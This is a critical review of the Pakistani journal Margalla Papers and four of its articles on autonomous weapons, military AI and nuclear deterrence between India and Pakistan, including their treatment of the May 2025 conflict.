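# Margalla Papers and its articles on military AI and India–Pakistan strategic stability

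## The journal, its publisher and the deterrence terms it uses

*Margalla Papers* is a peer-reviewed journal of international affairs and security, named after the hills on the edge of Islamabad. Pakistan's National Defence University (NDU), which trains senior officers and officials, publishes it twice a year. Between December 2023 and June 2026, the journal carried four articles on autonomous weapons, military AI and deterrence, three of them about the nuclear rivalry between India and Pakistan. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025, in a conflict that India calls Operation Sindoor and Pakistani sources call Marka-e-Haq or Bunyanum Marsoos. A general heads the university, but the journal's value as a guide to what Pakistan's security establishment thinks about AI depends first on who runs the journal and who writes for it.

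### A military university and its periodicals

The university's research arm, the Institute for Strategic Studies, Research and Analysis (ISSRA), produces the journal. Margalla Papers' *About the Journal* page gives contact details for the editor but no name. Major General Muhammad Raza Aizad was ISSRA's director general in May 2023, when he led a university delegation to the NATO Defense College.

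The university began in 1970 as a military training college, according to Times Higher Education's *National Defence University* profile. Pakistan's president is its chancellor, a senior officer runs it, and it teaches strategic planning to people from several levels of the military and the government. The National Defence University says the college moved to its present Islamabad site in August 1995 and received its university charter in March 2007. The armed forces decide what its most senior courses teach. In February 2009, a conference of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, which brings together the heads of the three services, merged two older courses into the National Security and War Course, which has one term on national security and one on military strategy.

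Participants in that course now have their own journal, the National Defence University's *Horizon*. Its masthead (2026) lists the university's president, Lieutenant General Babar Iftikhar, as patron-in-chief and two major generals as patrons. The first volume includes a paper on AI, warfare and Pakistan's national security by eight authors, including one from Saudi Arabia and one from Sri Lanka. *Horizon* is a better starting point than *Margalla Papers* for learning what officers at the university write about AI.

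*Margalla Papers* has no connection to the National Defense University in Washington, which has a similar name to the journal's publisher but belongs to the US Department of Defense. *NDU Journal* is a sister publication, published annually in Islamabad. According to its *About the Journal*, it covers Pakistan's national security, while *Margalla Papers* covers world politics, foreign policy and international law. *NDU Journal* published *AI Integration in Indian Military*, in which Khurshid and Zaman (2024) survey Indian programmes and urge Pakistan to bring AI into its own defence sector.

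*Margalla Papers* has appeared regularly since 1997, according to its archiving record, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences' catalogue gives the same starting year. The volume numbers fit, since volume 27 is from 2023. *About the Journal* says that Pakistan's Higher Education Commission (HEC) has recognised and indexed the journal since 1997, but Pakistan created the HEC only in 2002, so it cannot have recognised the journal before then.

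### What the journal asks for and how it selects

Margalla Papers' *Call for Papers* for the first issue of 2026 lists ten areas. One covers nuclear weapons, armaments and proliferation. Another covers international security, defence collaboration, treaties, alliances, UN peacekeeping and international law, and the last covers any other global or regional subject. Neither this call nor the one for 2025 lists AI, so a paper on AI has to be submitted under another heading.

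The December 2023 issue of Margalla Papers shows the journal's orientation better than the list does. It has nine articles and three book reviews. The first three articles cover dangers that their authors trace to India or to new weapons in the region: India's naval nuclear forces, its interest in striking Pakistan's arsenal, and autonomous weapons. A fourth argues that American strategy will make India more hostile towards Pakistan. The rest cover the South China Sea, Afghanistan, the Black Sea and the European Union. The authors writing about India start from a Pakistani view of the threat and work out its consequences. None of the abstracts describes testing whether that view is correct.

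Manuscripts run to 5,000–6,000 words, and authors pay no fee. Under Margalla Papers' *Publication Policy*, the editorial team first checks each paper for scope, format, originality and plagiarism, and can reject it at that point. Reviewers in Pakistan and abroad then read it blind. The author revises, the reviewers may see the paper again, and the editors accept or reject it based on the reviewers' recommendations. The policy also promises independent editorial decisions, free of commercial interest. Because the journal's publisher answers to a general, a sceptical reader would worry more about military influence, but the passage on independence mentions only commercial interest.

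The policy also requires that the "responsible authorities" where the work was done have approved the manuscript. Academic publishers everywhere use such wording, so it does not prove official vetting. A disclaimer on the journal's site says that articles express their authors' personal views and do not imply the university's policy.

The calls for 2025 and 2026 both closed on 31 March, and the issues that followed are dated 30 June, which leaves only three months for review, revision and printing. The schedule is flexible, though. One of the four articles, published in June 2025, briefly assesses the fighting of that May, which began more than five weeks after submissions had closed. The passage must have been added during the editorial process, or the paper must have been submitted late.

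HEC recognition matters to authors because Pakistani universities count articles in recognised journals when they appoint and promote academic staff. It also comes with rules on peer review. NDU Journal's *Peer Review Policy* cites the commission's requirement that reviewers come from outside both the editorial board and the publishing institute, and *Margalla Papers* states that it follows the same HEC guidelines. Recognition is therefore some assurance that people outside the university have read a paper, but little assurance that they tested its argument rigorously.

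### Four articles, eight authors

The first of the four, *Potential Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems on Strategic Stability* (Masood and Baig, 2023), appeared on 31 December 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Maryyum Masood and Muhammad Ali Baig were research officers at the Centre for International Strategic Studies (CISS), a think tank in Islamabad.

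*Assessing Military Necessity of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) in Armed Conflicts* (Shahid and Jamil, 2024) appeared a year later and uses the missile exchange between Iran and Israel as its case. Dua Shahid was a master's student at the Centre for International Peace and Stability, part of the National University of Sciences and Technology (NUST), a state university.

*India's Acquisition of Strategic Non-Nuclear Weapons in the Third Nuclear Age* (Khan, Masood and Saqib, 2025), the next article, is dated 30 June 2025. It is about conventional, cyber and space weapons that can threaten what nuclear deterrence depends on. All three authors came from CISS. The lead author, Anum Khan, also worked with a University of Leicester project called "Third Nuclear Age", a phrase that appears in the article's title.

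The most recent article, *Deterrence in Transition* (Waseem, Wasay and Jamil, 2026), is dated 30 June 2026. Rubina Waseem and Ansar Jamil teach at the same NUST centre, and Abdul Wasay is an independent analyst.

Eight people wrote the four articles, with Masood and Jamil each co-writing two. Four gave CISS as their affiliation, three belong to NUST, and none gave a post at the National Defence University. Officers do publish in the journal: the December 2023 issue has an article on the South China Sea by Sajjad Hussain Awan, who is listed with the letters of a Pakistani military decoration. But on AI and deterrence, the university has published civilian researchers from other institutions. The articles are therefore much better evidence of what its editors and reviewers consider worth publishing than of what its generals believe.

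CORE lists 273 items from *Margalla Papers*, including at least one more article on military AI, "Robotic Replication of Living Things and Implications for Warfare" (2025).

### Deterrence between India and Pakistan

These articles use terms that strategists first developed for the United States and the Soviet Union. Deterring an opponent means making it expect to lose more than it could gain by attacking. Drawing on earlier scholars, Waseem and colleagues write that deterrence requires credibility, communication and the adversary's perception of costs and benefits. The third requirement is difficult because it depends on what the adversary believes.

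**Strategic stability** is a condition in which rival nuclear states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms. Deterrence theorists have usually counted submarines with nuclear missiles as stabilising, because they can survive a surprise attack and so give their owner less reason to fire early. Gulshan Bibi and Brice Tseen Fu Lee, writing in the December 2023 issue of Margalla Papers, see India's sea-based weapons as a danger, because they drive an arms build-up and are exposed to accidents, sabotage and failures of command. Both views can be correct, since a weapon can reduce the incentive to strike first while encouraging an arms race. An author who calls a weapon destabilising may mean that it encourages a first strike or an arms race, so it helps to check which.

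The **nuclear threshold** is the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Pakistan has never published its own. The closest thing to an official description came from Khalid Kidwai, then head of the military body that manages the arsenal, in an interview that two Italian physicists published in January 2002. Kidwai named four circumstances: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its land or air forces, strangles it economically, or destabilises it from within. He gave no figures for any of them. This vagueness is useful to Pakistan because an Indian commander who does not know where the threshold is has to stay well below it.

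India and Pakistan can still fight below the nuclear threshold. In a 2024 article that CORE lists under *Margalla Papers*, Nasir Mehmood and Syeda Zainab Asif studied the Kargil war of 1999 and the air clash that followed India's strike on Balakot in 2019. They credit conventional forces and skilful planning with denying each opponent its aims and preventing the use of nuclear weapons.

**Cold Start** is an Indian army concept for a limited attack that is meant to stay below Pakistan's nuclear threshold. Smaller forces based near the border would attack within days, seize a shallow strip of land and stop before Pakistan had reason to use nuclear weapons. The concept emerged after gunmen attacked the parliament in Delhi in December 2001. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised for war, but its heavy formations needed about three weeks to reach the border, which gave Pakistan time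 to prepare and foreign governments time to intervene. Indian governments avoided the term for years, and one army chief denied in 2010 that any such doctrine existed, but another acknowledged it in 2017. India presents the idea as a way to punish terrorist attacks without starting a general war.

Pakistan's reply was **full spectrum deterrence**, the policy of holding nuclear options against attacks at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Its best-known weapon is the Nasr, a missile first tested in 2011 with a range of about 60 km, which Pakistan could fire at an advancing armoured column. The Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil* estimates the arsenal at up to 170 weapons, on missiles with ranges from 60 to 2,750 km, and traces the posture from "minimum credible deterrence" to the present policy. Pakistan has added "quid pro quo plus", a promise to answer a limited Indian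 strike with a somewhat larger one. It has no declared nuclear doctrine, and the Stimson Center's analysis finds that nuclear weapons cannot deter some of the external threats it faces. Pakistani scholars describe the policy as defensive. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, argues that Pakistan is modernising less to enlarge its arsenal than to ensure enough of it survives an attack to strike back.

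India has a declared nuclear doctrine, which its government summarised in January 2003. It promises **no first use**, meaning that India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, with an exception for a major attack with chemical or biological weapons. The retaliation for a nuclear attack will be massive. The inclusion of forces anywhere matters for Cold Start because if Pakistan fired a Nasr at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, India's stated response would be the same as for a nuclear strike on Delhi.

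Indian strategists doubt that Pakistan would use a nuclear weapon on its own territory and accept Indian retaliation. Pakistani strategists doubt that India would destroy cities over the loss of a few dozen tanks. They also do not trust India's no-first-use pledge at all, because a government could quickly abandon it. India's defence minister gave them grounds for this distrust in August 2019, when he said that the policy still stood but that its future depended on circumstances.

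Their stronger evidence concerns **counterforce**, which means targeting an opponent's military assets, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. A country that hopes to disarm its opponent needs accurate weapons to hit enemy launchers, but a country that only retaliates has limited use for them because many of those launchers would already be empty. In the December 2023 issue of Margalla Papers, Mubeen Ashraf and Syed Saif ul Haq argue from official declarations and military posturing that India is moving toward counterforce. India's published doctrine makes no such claim, and accurate missiles have other uses, some of them against China. Pakistan's planners cannot tell from the missiles alone whether India is preparing for counterforce. They would also have little time to decide in a crisis, because a ballistic missile would take under ten minutes to fly between the two countries,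 according to Masood and Baig.

That uncertainty is the root of the **security dilemma**, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. As Khurshid and Zaman explain it, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe, although neither may have intended harm. They apply it to Chinese spending on military AI, which alarms India, whose own programmes then alarm Pakistan. Articles in the journal often use the term more loosely. Masood and Baig, for example, write that the flow of technology to India has worsened "Pakistan's security dilemma", but in Herz's sense India faces the dilemma too, partly because of the Nasr.

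## 2023–2024: autonomous weapons as a nuclear risk and as a military necessity

Masood and Baig apply the security dilemma to autonomous weapons, which they hypothesise will lower the nuclear threshold in South Asia and weaken deterrence. Most of the danger they describe comes from conventional weapons. In their account, a drone with no nuclear role could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up the fighting around it.

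### Machine speed and the nuclear decision

A weapon that selects its own targets can strike without waiting for an operator to approve each attack, so a force with such weapons can act faster than one that relies on human decisions. Masood and Baig point out that an army facing these weapons can therefore lose at machine speed.

A government that expects to lose this way has a reason to change how it controls its nuclear weapons. It may fear decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications before they can order a response. One protection is to pre-delegate launch authority, which means permitting commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons without a further order. Another is **launch on warning**, a posture of firing them once sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands.

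Pre-delegation and launch on warning both make decapitation less useful to the enemy, but they also make accidents more likely. Pre-delegation gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to more people, most of whom would know little about the war beyond their own sector. Launch on warning gives leaders less than the missile's flight time to work out whether an alarm is real, and between India and Pakistan that flight time is under ten minutes. Masood and Baig add that autonomy is only part of the cause. The underlying problem, they argue, is the pace of war, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect.

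Masood and Baig use a Soviet case as their example of a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning facility when the system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not call for retaliation. (The alarm came from satellites, not from radar as Masood and Baig write.) The case is good evidence that automated warning can fail and that a sceptical officer can contain the failure. It is not evidence for the earlier steps, since the Soviet Union was not losing a conventional war at the time. The danger in South Asia also looks greater than Masood and Baig spell out, because India and Pakistan are closer together than the superpowers were and their officers would have less time to check a warning.

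In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) also find that AI outside nuclear systems may shorten the time for decisions and increase the risk of miscalculation. They worry about software that advises commanders as well, because a recommendation whose basis nobody can inspect may push a leader towards acting. Masood and Baig pay much less attention to such software, although an army could adopt it well before trusting a weapon to choose targets.

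Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that invite escalation at machine speed. If that is right, the key question for South Asia is how many of its nuclear weapons Pakistan expects to survive an Indian attack. Masood and Baig describe the Indian missiles and missile defences that threaten those weapons, but do not assess how many would survive.

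They are also unclear about which country would adopt the dangerous posture. They argue in general that the technologically weaker state would, which in this rivalry means Pakistan. When they turn to the region, however, they write that new technology will enable India to adopt launch on warning, which they treat as equivalent to first use. The two differ because a state that launches on warning believes it is retaliating. A country that is winning a war fought at machine speed also has the least reason to put its nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert. The switch may reflect a reluctance that Topychkanov (2020) describes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid discussing how their own country might come to use nuclear weapons, because doing so might expose its vulnerabilities.

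Another problem with the hypothesis is that a state that fires because of a false alarm wrongly believes that the enemy has crossed its nuclear threshold, but hasn't lowered that threshold. A faster war could also bring Pakistan to its threshold sooner without moving it. One of the four circumstances that Kidwai named was the destruction of a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces. If autonomous weapons could do that in two days instead of two weeks, Pakistan would face the same decision with much less time for diplomacy. Pre-delegation comes closest to lowering the threshold, since a commander facing the loss of a whole division might fire earlier than the prime minister would.

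### Command systems, arms races and armed groups

Masood and Baig describe several other routes to escalation, one of which needs no autonomous weapons. Satellites, sensors and communication links often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might disable them to win a conventional battle, perhaps without knowing about their nuclear role, and the defender might mistake this for the start of a strike on its nuclear arsenal. Masood and Baig cite the nuclear policy analyst James Acton on this danger and add that such systems are less protected than purely nuclear ones. This is probably their best-supported route, but they don't identify any Indian or Pakistani system with both roles.

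Their account of an arms race describes weaker states' purchases of autonomous weapons in two different ways. In one passage, these states buy the weapons as an affordable deterrent, to preserve stability and make escalation less likely. In another, the same purchases upset the regional balance and fuel an arms race. Both could happen, but a Pakistani reader would want to know which to expect, since Pakistan is the obvious candidate to buy such weapons.

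They also argue that states will start wars more readily when they can attack without risking many of their own people. That is plausible for India and Pakistan, which have fought limited engagements below the nuclear threshold. Yet unmanned weapons could also make a crisis easier to end. In February 2019 Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, which raised the stakes for both governments, and the loss of a drone would have mattered less.

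Masood and Baig count more than 400 drone attacks by non-state actors, including a January 2018 attack by 13 drones on two Russian bases in Syria. They imagine the Baluchistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that they call an Indian proxy, acquiring autonomous weapons. But they acknowledge that the drones in their examples did not use AI, and they expect the harm in Baluchistan to be mainly to investment and Chinese-funded infrastructure. They don't explain how any of this would lead to nuclear use. The Sri Lankan researcher Malinda Meegoda had given an explanation in a chapter of Topychkanov's volume: a state may be unable to tell who carried out a cyberattack, and so may blame its rival for the work of an armed group.

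### The evidence about India

Masood and Baig present no original data. They conducted no interviews or war games, and they did not examine whether faster weapons had changed anyone's nuclear posture in past crises. They never say what result would count against their hypothesis. Their 63 notes cite government documents and think-tank studies, but also much weaker sources, including a fan-edited wiki on military history for the definition of a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

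Masood and Baig mostly list Indian programmes. India has installed 140 AI-aided surveillance systems along its borders with Pakistan and China. These combine cameras, sensors and radar feeds to detect intruders and classify targets. In July 2022, India's defence minister launched 75 AI products for military use. Masood and Baig include autonomous weapons among the product categories, but they do not identify a product that would choose a target and fire at it unaided. India's Combat Air Teaming System (CATS) pairs a crewed aircraft with stealthy drones that carry sensors or weapons. The Stealth Wing Flying Testbed (SWiFT) is an experimental aircraft for testing technology for future combat drones. The list also includes an armed ground vehicle that can operate autonomously and a remotely operated tank.

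These programmes show that India wants more unmanned and AI-aided forces, and Pakistani planners have good reason to watch them. But they don't establish that India is close to fielding autonomous weapons, as Masood and Baig use the term. An aircraft can fly itself without choosing what to attack, and a person controls a remotely operated tank. A border system that classifies intruders comes closer, since an engineer could connect it to a gun, but Masood and Baig give no evidence that anyone has done so.

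Their statements about timing are hard to reconcile. They write that India has already added autonomous weapons to its arsenal, but also that its work on AI weapons is at a preliminary stage. For the second reason, they consider a war involving AI between the region's nuclear powers improbable for now, though they call the arrival of fully autonomous weapons in South Asia inevitable. It is reasonable to worry about a distant danger, but the argument is then about what India might build, which a list of its current programmes can support only indirectly.

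### What Indian and Pakistani authors wrote in 2020

Topychkanov's volume grew out of a workshop in Colombo in February 2019 and records how Indian and Pakistani specialists saw the problem before the current wave of AI. The two Indian contributors disagreed about how much AI would change. Kritika Roy, of a defence institute in New Delhi, thought India would need many years to put autonomy into its most critical systems because its procurement was slow and risk-averse. Yet Roy anticipated much of the mechanism that Masood and Baig later described. Roy warned that fully autonomous offensive weapons might frighten an opponent into striking first, and compared their possible interactions to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs set off a stock market collapse that nobody had intended.

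Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, thought that swarms of small armed drones could do as much damage as nuclear weapons, without the radiation, and could displace tactical nuclear weapons from the battlefield. He also wanted robotic sentinels on India's borders. If India could devastate Pakistani forces without using a nuclear weapon, Pakistan would have to decide whether to use one first. Masood and Baig fear a similar situation, and citing an Indian officer with these views would have helped their case and alarmed Pakistani readers more than the list of products does.

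The Pakistani contributor was Saima Aman Sial, a researcher at CISS with a master's degree from the National Defence University. Sial thought India was moving towards counterforce and feared that AI would help it find Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which rely on concealment and mobility. But Sial also described safeguards that complicate Masood and Baig's chain. Pakistan's political leaders would keep the final decision to launch. The country also stored its warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, so it would have to fit them first and could not launch on warning within ten minutes. But Sial expected this separation to end for weapons at sea and thought that Indian advances might push both countries towards higher readiness.

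Masood and Baig could also have used Sial's point that a state responds to what it believes about its rival's AI, which may differ from what the rival actually has. If Pakistan believed that India was about to field autonomous weapons, it might change its nuclear posture even if the Indian programmes were years from working.

Masood and Baig follow this volume closely in places. Their judgement that an AI war is improbable for now matches a passage by Topychkanov, including the list of disputes that might change it (Kashmir, the Himalayas, the ocean and space). Their closing warning about precision munitions, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons is nearly the same as Sial's. They cite SIPRI's earlier volume on Europe and North America but not the South Asian one. Sial worked at the same centre, which may explain part of the overlap. Claims that appear in both works should not count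 as two independent assessments.

Masood and Baig's recommendations are inconsistent too. They praise Pakistan for calling in 2013 for a ban on autonomous weapons and credit its campaign with helping to make an AI war less likely. But in their conclusion they list banning among "impractical options" and ask for a treaty and a non-proliferation regime instead. A treaty could restrict these weapons without banning them all, but Masood and Baig don't say what theirs would permit. They also don't consider that a non-proliferation regime might let the states that already have autonomous weapons keep them. Pakistan, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be unlikely to welcome that. Their proposal for an international norm against attacking nuclear command and control is more practical, because governments could discuss it without first agreeing on what counts as an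 autonomous weapon.

### Autonomous weapons as a military necessity

A year later, Shahid and Jamil asked what autonomous weapons could do for an army that had them. Their view is closer to that of Khurshid and Zaman, who wanted Pakistan to bring AI into its own defence sector. Shahid and Jamil use the theory of a revolution in military affairs, which holds that new technology transforms war when armed forces also change their organisation and methods, but most of their evidence is about the technology.

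They held structured interviews with 13 people, chosen for their experience, in April and May 2024. They quote twelve of them: eight military officers, two legal experts, a weapons expert and an expert on revolutions in military affairs. They give no names, ranks or nationalities, but one officer compares the cost of drones with that of F-16 jets and Cobra helicopters, both of which Pakistan flies, so at least some of the officers were probably Pakistani. The interviews are a small sample of military opinion, and all the quoted answers favour autonomous weapons. The officers expect the weapons to be accurate, fast, cheap and tireless, and to keep soldiers out of danger. Even the two legal experts are quoted only on military benefits, one on increasing enemy casualties and the other on moving soldiers to safer areas.

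In the law of armed conflict, military necessity permits the force needed to achieve a legitimate military objective, provided that no other rule forbids it. Shahid and Jamil start close to this meaning, writing that necessity justifies force only to achieve the military objective. But they then treat necessity as advantage and sort the interviewees' answers into tactical and strategic benefits. This leaves a serious gap, because a weapon can be very useful without being necessary. To show necessity, they would have to ask whether a remotely piloted drone, or no strike at all, could have achieved the same objective with less harm.

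Shahid and Jamil also define autonomous weapons much more broadly than Masood and Baig do. Their definition covers any system that can accomplish its mission "with limited or without human intervention", including remotely piloted Predator drones and Patriot missile batteries. They accept that no one has fully developed weapons that operate without human involvement, yet they give examples of such weapons, including a South Korean sentry gun and a British experimental aircraft that they class as semi-autonomous in later tables.

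The wide definition lets Shahid and Jamil use the missile exchange between Iran and Israel in April 2024 as a case study. Among Iran's weapons, they count the Shahed-131 and Shahed-136 drones, because these fly themselves to their targets, and the Paveh cruise missile, because it can navigate around defences. Among Israel's, they count homing missiles and Iron Dome, which uses AI to help detect and intercept incoming weapons. But people choose a Shahed's target and program in its location before launch. The US definition that Shahid and Jamil quote covers only weapons that select targets as well as engage them, so it excludes the Shahed. Iron Dome comes closer because it has to sort incoming threats within seconds.

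The article concludes that these weapons let Iran launch a large, precise attack with no collateral damage, let Israel defend itself, and stabilised deterrence between the two. The exchange does not support this well. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of the Iranian drones and missiles, so the attack is weak evidence of their precision. Falling debris badly injured a seven-year-old girl in southern Israel. The defence also relied on pilots in crewed aircraft, who shot down many of the drones. Deterrence did not hold for long either. Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024, two months before the article appeared, and the two countries went to war in June 2025.

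Shahid and Jamil's article also shows signs of hasty editing. They date the Israeli strike that provoked Iran to 18 April, five days after Iran's response, but the strike took place on 1 April. They recommend that engineers refine targeting systems "to avoid discrimination between civilian or military targets", which is the opposite of what the law requires and presumably of what they meant.

Their other recommendations are more cautious than their findings. They want human commanders to keep control of life-and-death decisions, weapons that comply with the law of armed conflict, and a legal framework that settles who is liable when something goes wrong. They don't discuss the military advantages that human control could sacrifice. Several of the advantages their interviewees value, such as quick decisions and the ability to keep operating when communications fail, depend on having no human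 in contact with the weapon.

### Do the two articles conflict?

Masood and Baig don't contradict Shahid and Jamil on most points, because a weapon can help a commander win a battle and still raise the risk of nuclear war. Masood and Baig also list military advantages of autonomous weapons, including faster targeting and the ability to keep attacking when an enemy jams communications. But the two pairs sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Shahid and Jamil cite Masood and Baig only for the point that autonomous weapons are cheap and quick to produce, which they count as a strategic benefit. Masood and Baig had made that point to explain why it would be so hard to stop the weapons from spreading.

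They do disagree about deterrence. Shahid and Jamil argue that a rapid, predictable response discourages attack and so makes escalation less likely, while Masood and Baig expect speed to push the weaker side towards its nuclear weapons. The Iran–Israel exchange cannot settle this, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to put on alert and about 1,000 km separates the two countries at their closest, whereas Indian and Pakistani forces face each other across a shared border. Shahid and Jamil do not apply their conclusions to that border, or ask what Pakistan should do if India gained the advantages they describe.

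## 2025–2026: AI in the articles written after the May 2025 conflict

A few months after Shahid and Jamil's article appeared, India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones, cruise missiles and guided rockets. The journal's next two articles on deterrence treat that fighting as evidence of how technology is changing the rivalry, though they discuss missiles and drones much more than AI.

### Four days of fighting

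On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On the night of 6–7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy* (Tarapore 2026) describes how Pakistan retaliated and the two sides then hit a growing set of military targets before agreeing to a ceasefire. RSIS's *India*, a review of 2025 from a Singapore graduate school, calls the confrontation the most serious between the two countries in over two decades.

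According to Waseem and colleagues, more than 100 aircraft took part in the air battle of 7 May, and both air forces fired long-range missiles from their own airspace. Both countries also used drones to find targets, attack them and probe air defences.

The governments still disagree about much of this. India says it hit militant camps on the first night, while Pakistan says the missiles destroyed mosques and killed civilians. Waseem and colleagues state as fact that Pakistan shot down six Indian jets, and Ahmad (2026), writing for another Pakistani think tank, counts seven. India's most senior military officer admitted at the end of May that India had lost aircraft, but he gave no number and rejected the figure of six. India later said it had shot down six Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denies. Pakistan credits American mediation for the ceasefire of 10 May, while India says the two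 militaries arranged it directly.

### Non-nuclear weapons that threaten a nuclear arsenal

Khan and colleagues take their framework from a 2021 article by Andrew Futter and Benjamin Zala, who divide nuclear history into three ages. The first was the US–Soviet rivalry, which lasted until 1989. In the second, from the 1990s into the 2000s, governments worried about nuclear weapons spreading to more states and to terrorists. The third combines new technology, competition among several great powers and disagreement over the rules of nuclear governance. Its characteristic weapons are **strategic non-nuclear weapons**, which can do jobs that once needed a nuclear warhead or can weaken an opponent's ability to retaliate.

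The danger for Pakistan is that India could use several capabilities together. Accurate conventional missiles could destroy some of Pakistan's nuclear launchers, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons could slow its response, and missile defences could stop whatever it still managed to fire. None of this would break India's no-first-use pledge, because India would not have used a nuclear weapon. Khan and colleagues also fear that missile defence will give India a false sense of invulnerability and tempt it to attempt such an attack. Pakistan's leaders would then have to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons or risk losing them. This is a better argument than the one Masood made with Baig in 2023, because it relies on weapons India already has, none of which needs to be autonomous.

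Khan and colleagues define strategic non-nuclear weapons much more broadly than their argument requires. Their definition includes hypersonic and cruise missiles, anti-satellite weapons, ransomware, lasers, missile defence, AI and weapons in orbit. Their examples include the American strike on a Syrian airbase in 2017 and the lasers that dazzled American pilots in Djibouti in 2018, neither of which threatened anyone's nuclear deterrent. They also write that these weapons can carry nuclear or conventional payloads, which makes no sense for a laser or a computer virus.

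If every accurate weapon counts as a strategic non-nuclear weapon, Pakistan has some too. Khan and colleagues list its Babur and Ra'ad-II cruise missiles as achievements. They call the drones Pakistan used in May 2025 "tactical non-nuclear weapons" but classify India's drones as strategic, without explaining the difference.

Khan and colleagues put AI near the end of their list, as a technology that makes the other weapons work better. It can sort large amounts of data to find targets, let weapons operate with less human intervention, and help attackers probe networks and deliver malware. They add that early-warning and nuclear command systems increasingly use machine learning, which they think makes these systems more vulnerable to cyberattack. They distinguish positive control, the assurance that nuclear weapons will work when leaders order their use, from negative control, the assurance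 that nobody will use them otherwise. An attack that blocks a launch order damages positive control, and one that forges an order or an alarm damages negative control. This distinction is useful for sorting the risks of AI, but they do not name any Indian AI system or say whether either country's warning network uses machine learning.

Khan and colleagues do not mention AI in their account of May 2025. They write that India fired SCALP cruise missiles from Rafale jets, BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles and Israeli-made Harop drones at important Pakistani military sites, while trying to stay below the nuclear threshold. Pakistan replied with Fateh-1 guided rockets, drones, electronic warfare and cyberattacks. The Harop, which Khan and colleagues treat only as a precise weapon, was probably the closest thing in the conflict to the autonomous weapons that Masood and Baig had warned about. It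 circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, and it can home in on radar signals by itself, although an operator can also guide it.

Their claim about the pace of escalation is better supported. They use the American strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", which ranks stages of conflict from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, and observe that India and Pakistan climbed to just below large-scale conventional war within days. They predict that in a future crisis such attacks could provoke Pakistan into using nuclear weapons first to avoid decapitation. The May fighting is evidence of rapid escalation but doesn't support this prediction, since India hit major air bases and Pakistan still answered with conventional weapons.

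### How much time a hypersonic missile leaves

Khan and colleagues write that missiles already take only a few minutes to fly from India to Pakistan, and that hypersonic weapons make the reaction time "approach zero". Hypersonic missiles fly at least five times the speed of sound, or about 1.5 km per second at high altitude. At that minimum speed, a missile would take nearly eight minutes to cover the roughly 700 km between Delhi and Islamabad.

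That is hardly an improvement on the ballistic missile, for which Masood and Baig gave a flight time of under ten minutes. A textbook estimate for the most efficient ballistic path gives about 380 seconds over 700 km (the square root of twice the distance divided by gravitational acceleration), plus a minute or so for the engine burn. A hypersonic missile would have to fly well above Mach 5 to arrive much sooner. At Mach 8 it would take just under five minutes.

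Reaction time also depends on when the defender detects the missile. Khan and colleagues say that hypersonic missiles fly too low for ground radar to detect reliably, but they give altitudes of 29 to 97 km. Even at 29 km, a missile would be above the horizon of a radar at the target from about 600 km away, though the radar would also need enough power to detect it. A cruise missile flying 100 metres above the ground stays below the horizon until it is about 40 km away, and a BrahMos could cover that distance in under a minute. Pakistan's airborne radars would detect it earlier if they were flying in the right place. The fear of having almost no time to react is therefore reasonable, but the BrahMos, which India has had for years and fired in May 2025, justifies it better than hypersonic missiles do.

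Khan and colleagues also use the BrahMos as their example of a local commander starting an escalation. They refer to a "2023 BrahMos missile crisis", but the missile landed in Pakistan on 9 March 2022, and a blog post from their institute, CISS, gives the right year. India called the launch accidental and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. The incident is a good example of weak negative control in peacetime, but it does not show a commander deciding to attack.

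### Declared red lines and a code of conduct

Khan and colleagues want Pakistan to say in advance which non-nuclear attacks it will not tolerate. Pakistan would state in its policy of full spectrum deterrence that precision strikes on critical infrastructure and drone attacks deep inside the country are acts of war. It would also warn that attacks on command centres, nuclear sites or military bases could bring broader retaliation.

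A published line would keep India from misjudging how Pakistan would see such an attack. But Pakistan has gained a good deal from keeping its nuclear threshold vague, and it would have to defend a published line each time India crossed it. If Pakistan had declared this line in April 2025, Indian drones would have crossed it by 8 May, when they reached Lahore and Karachi. The government would then have had to escalate or show that its warning was empty. A line that covered only attacks on nuclear forces and their command systems would be easier to believe, since India has its own reasons not to attack them.

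Their other proposals are more modest, and Pakistan could carry them out without India's agreement. Pakistan would harden and duplicate its command systems, so that a first strike could not paralyse it, and spread its nuclear forces across land, sea and air. It would also set up an inter-services cyber command to coordinate defence against attacks on its networks.

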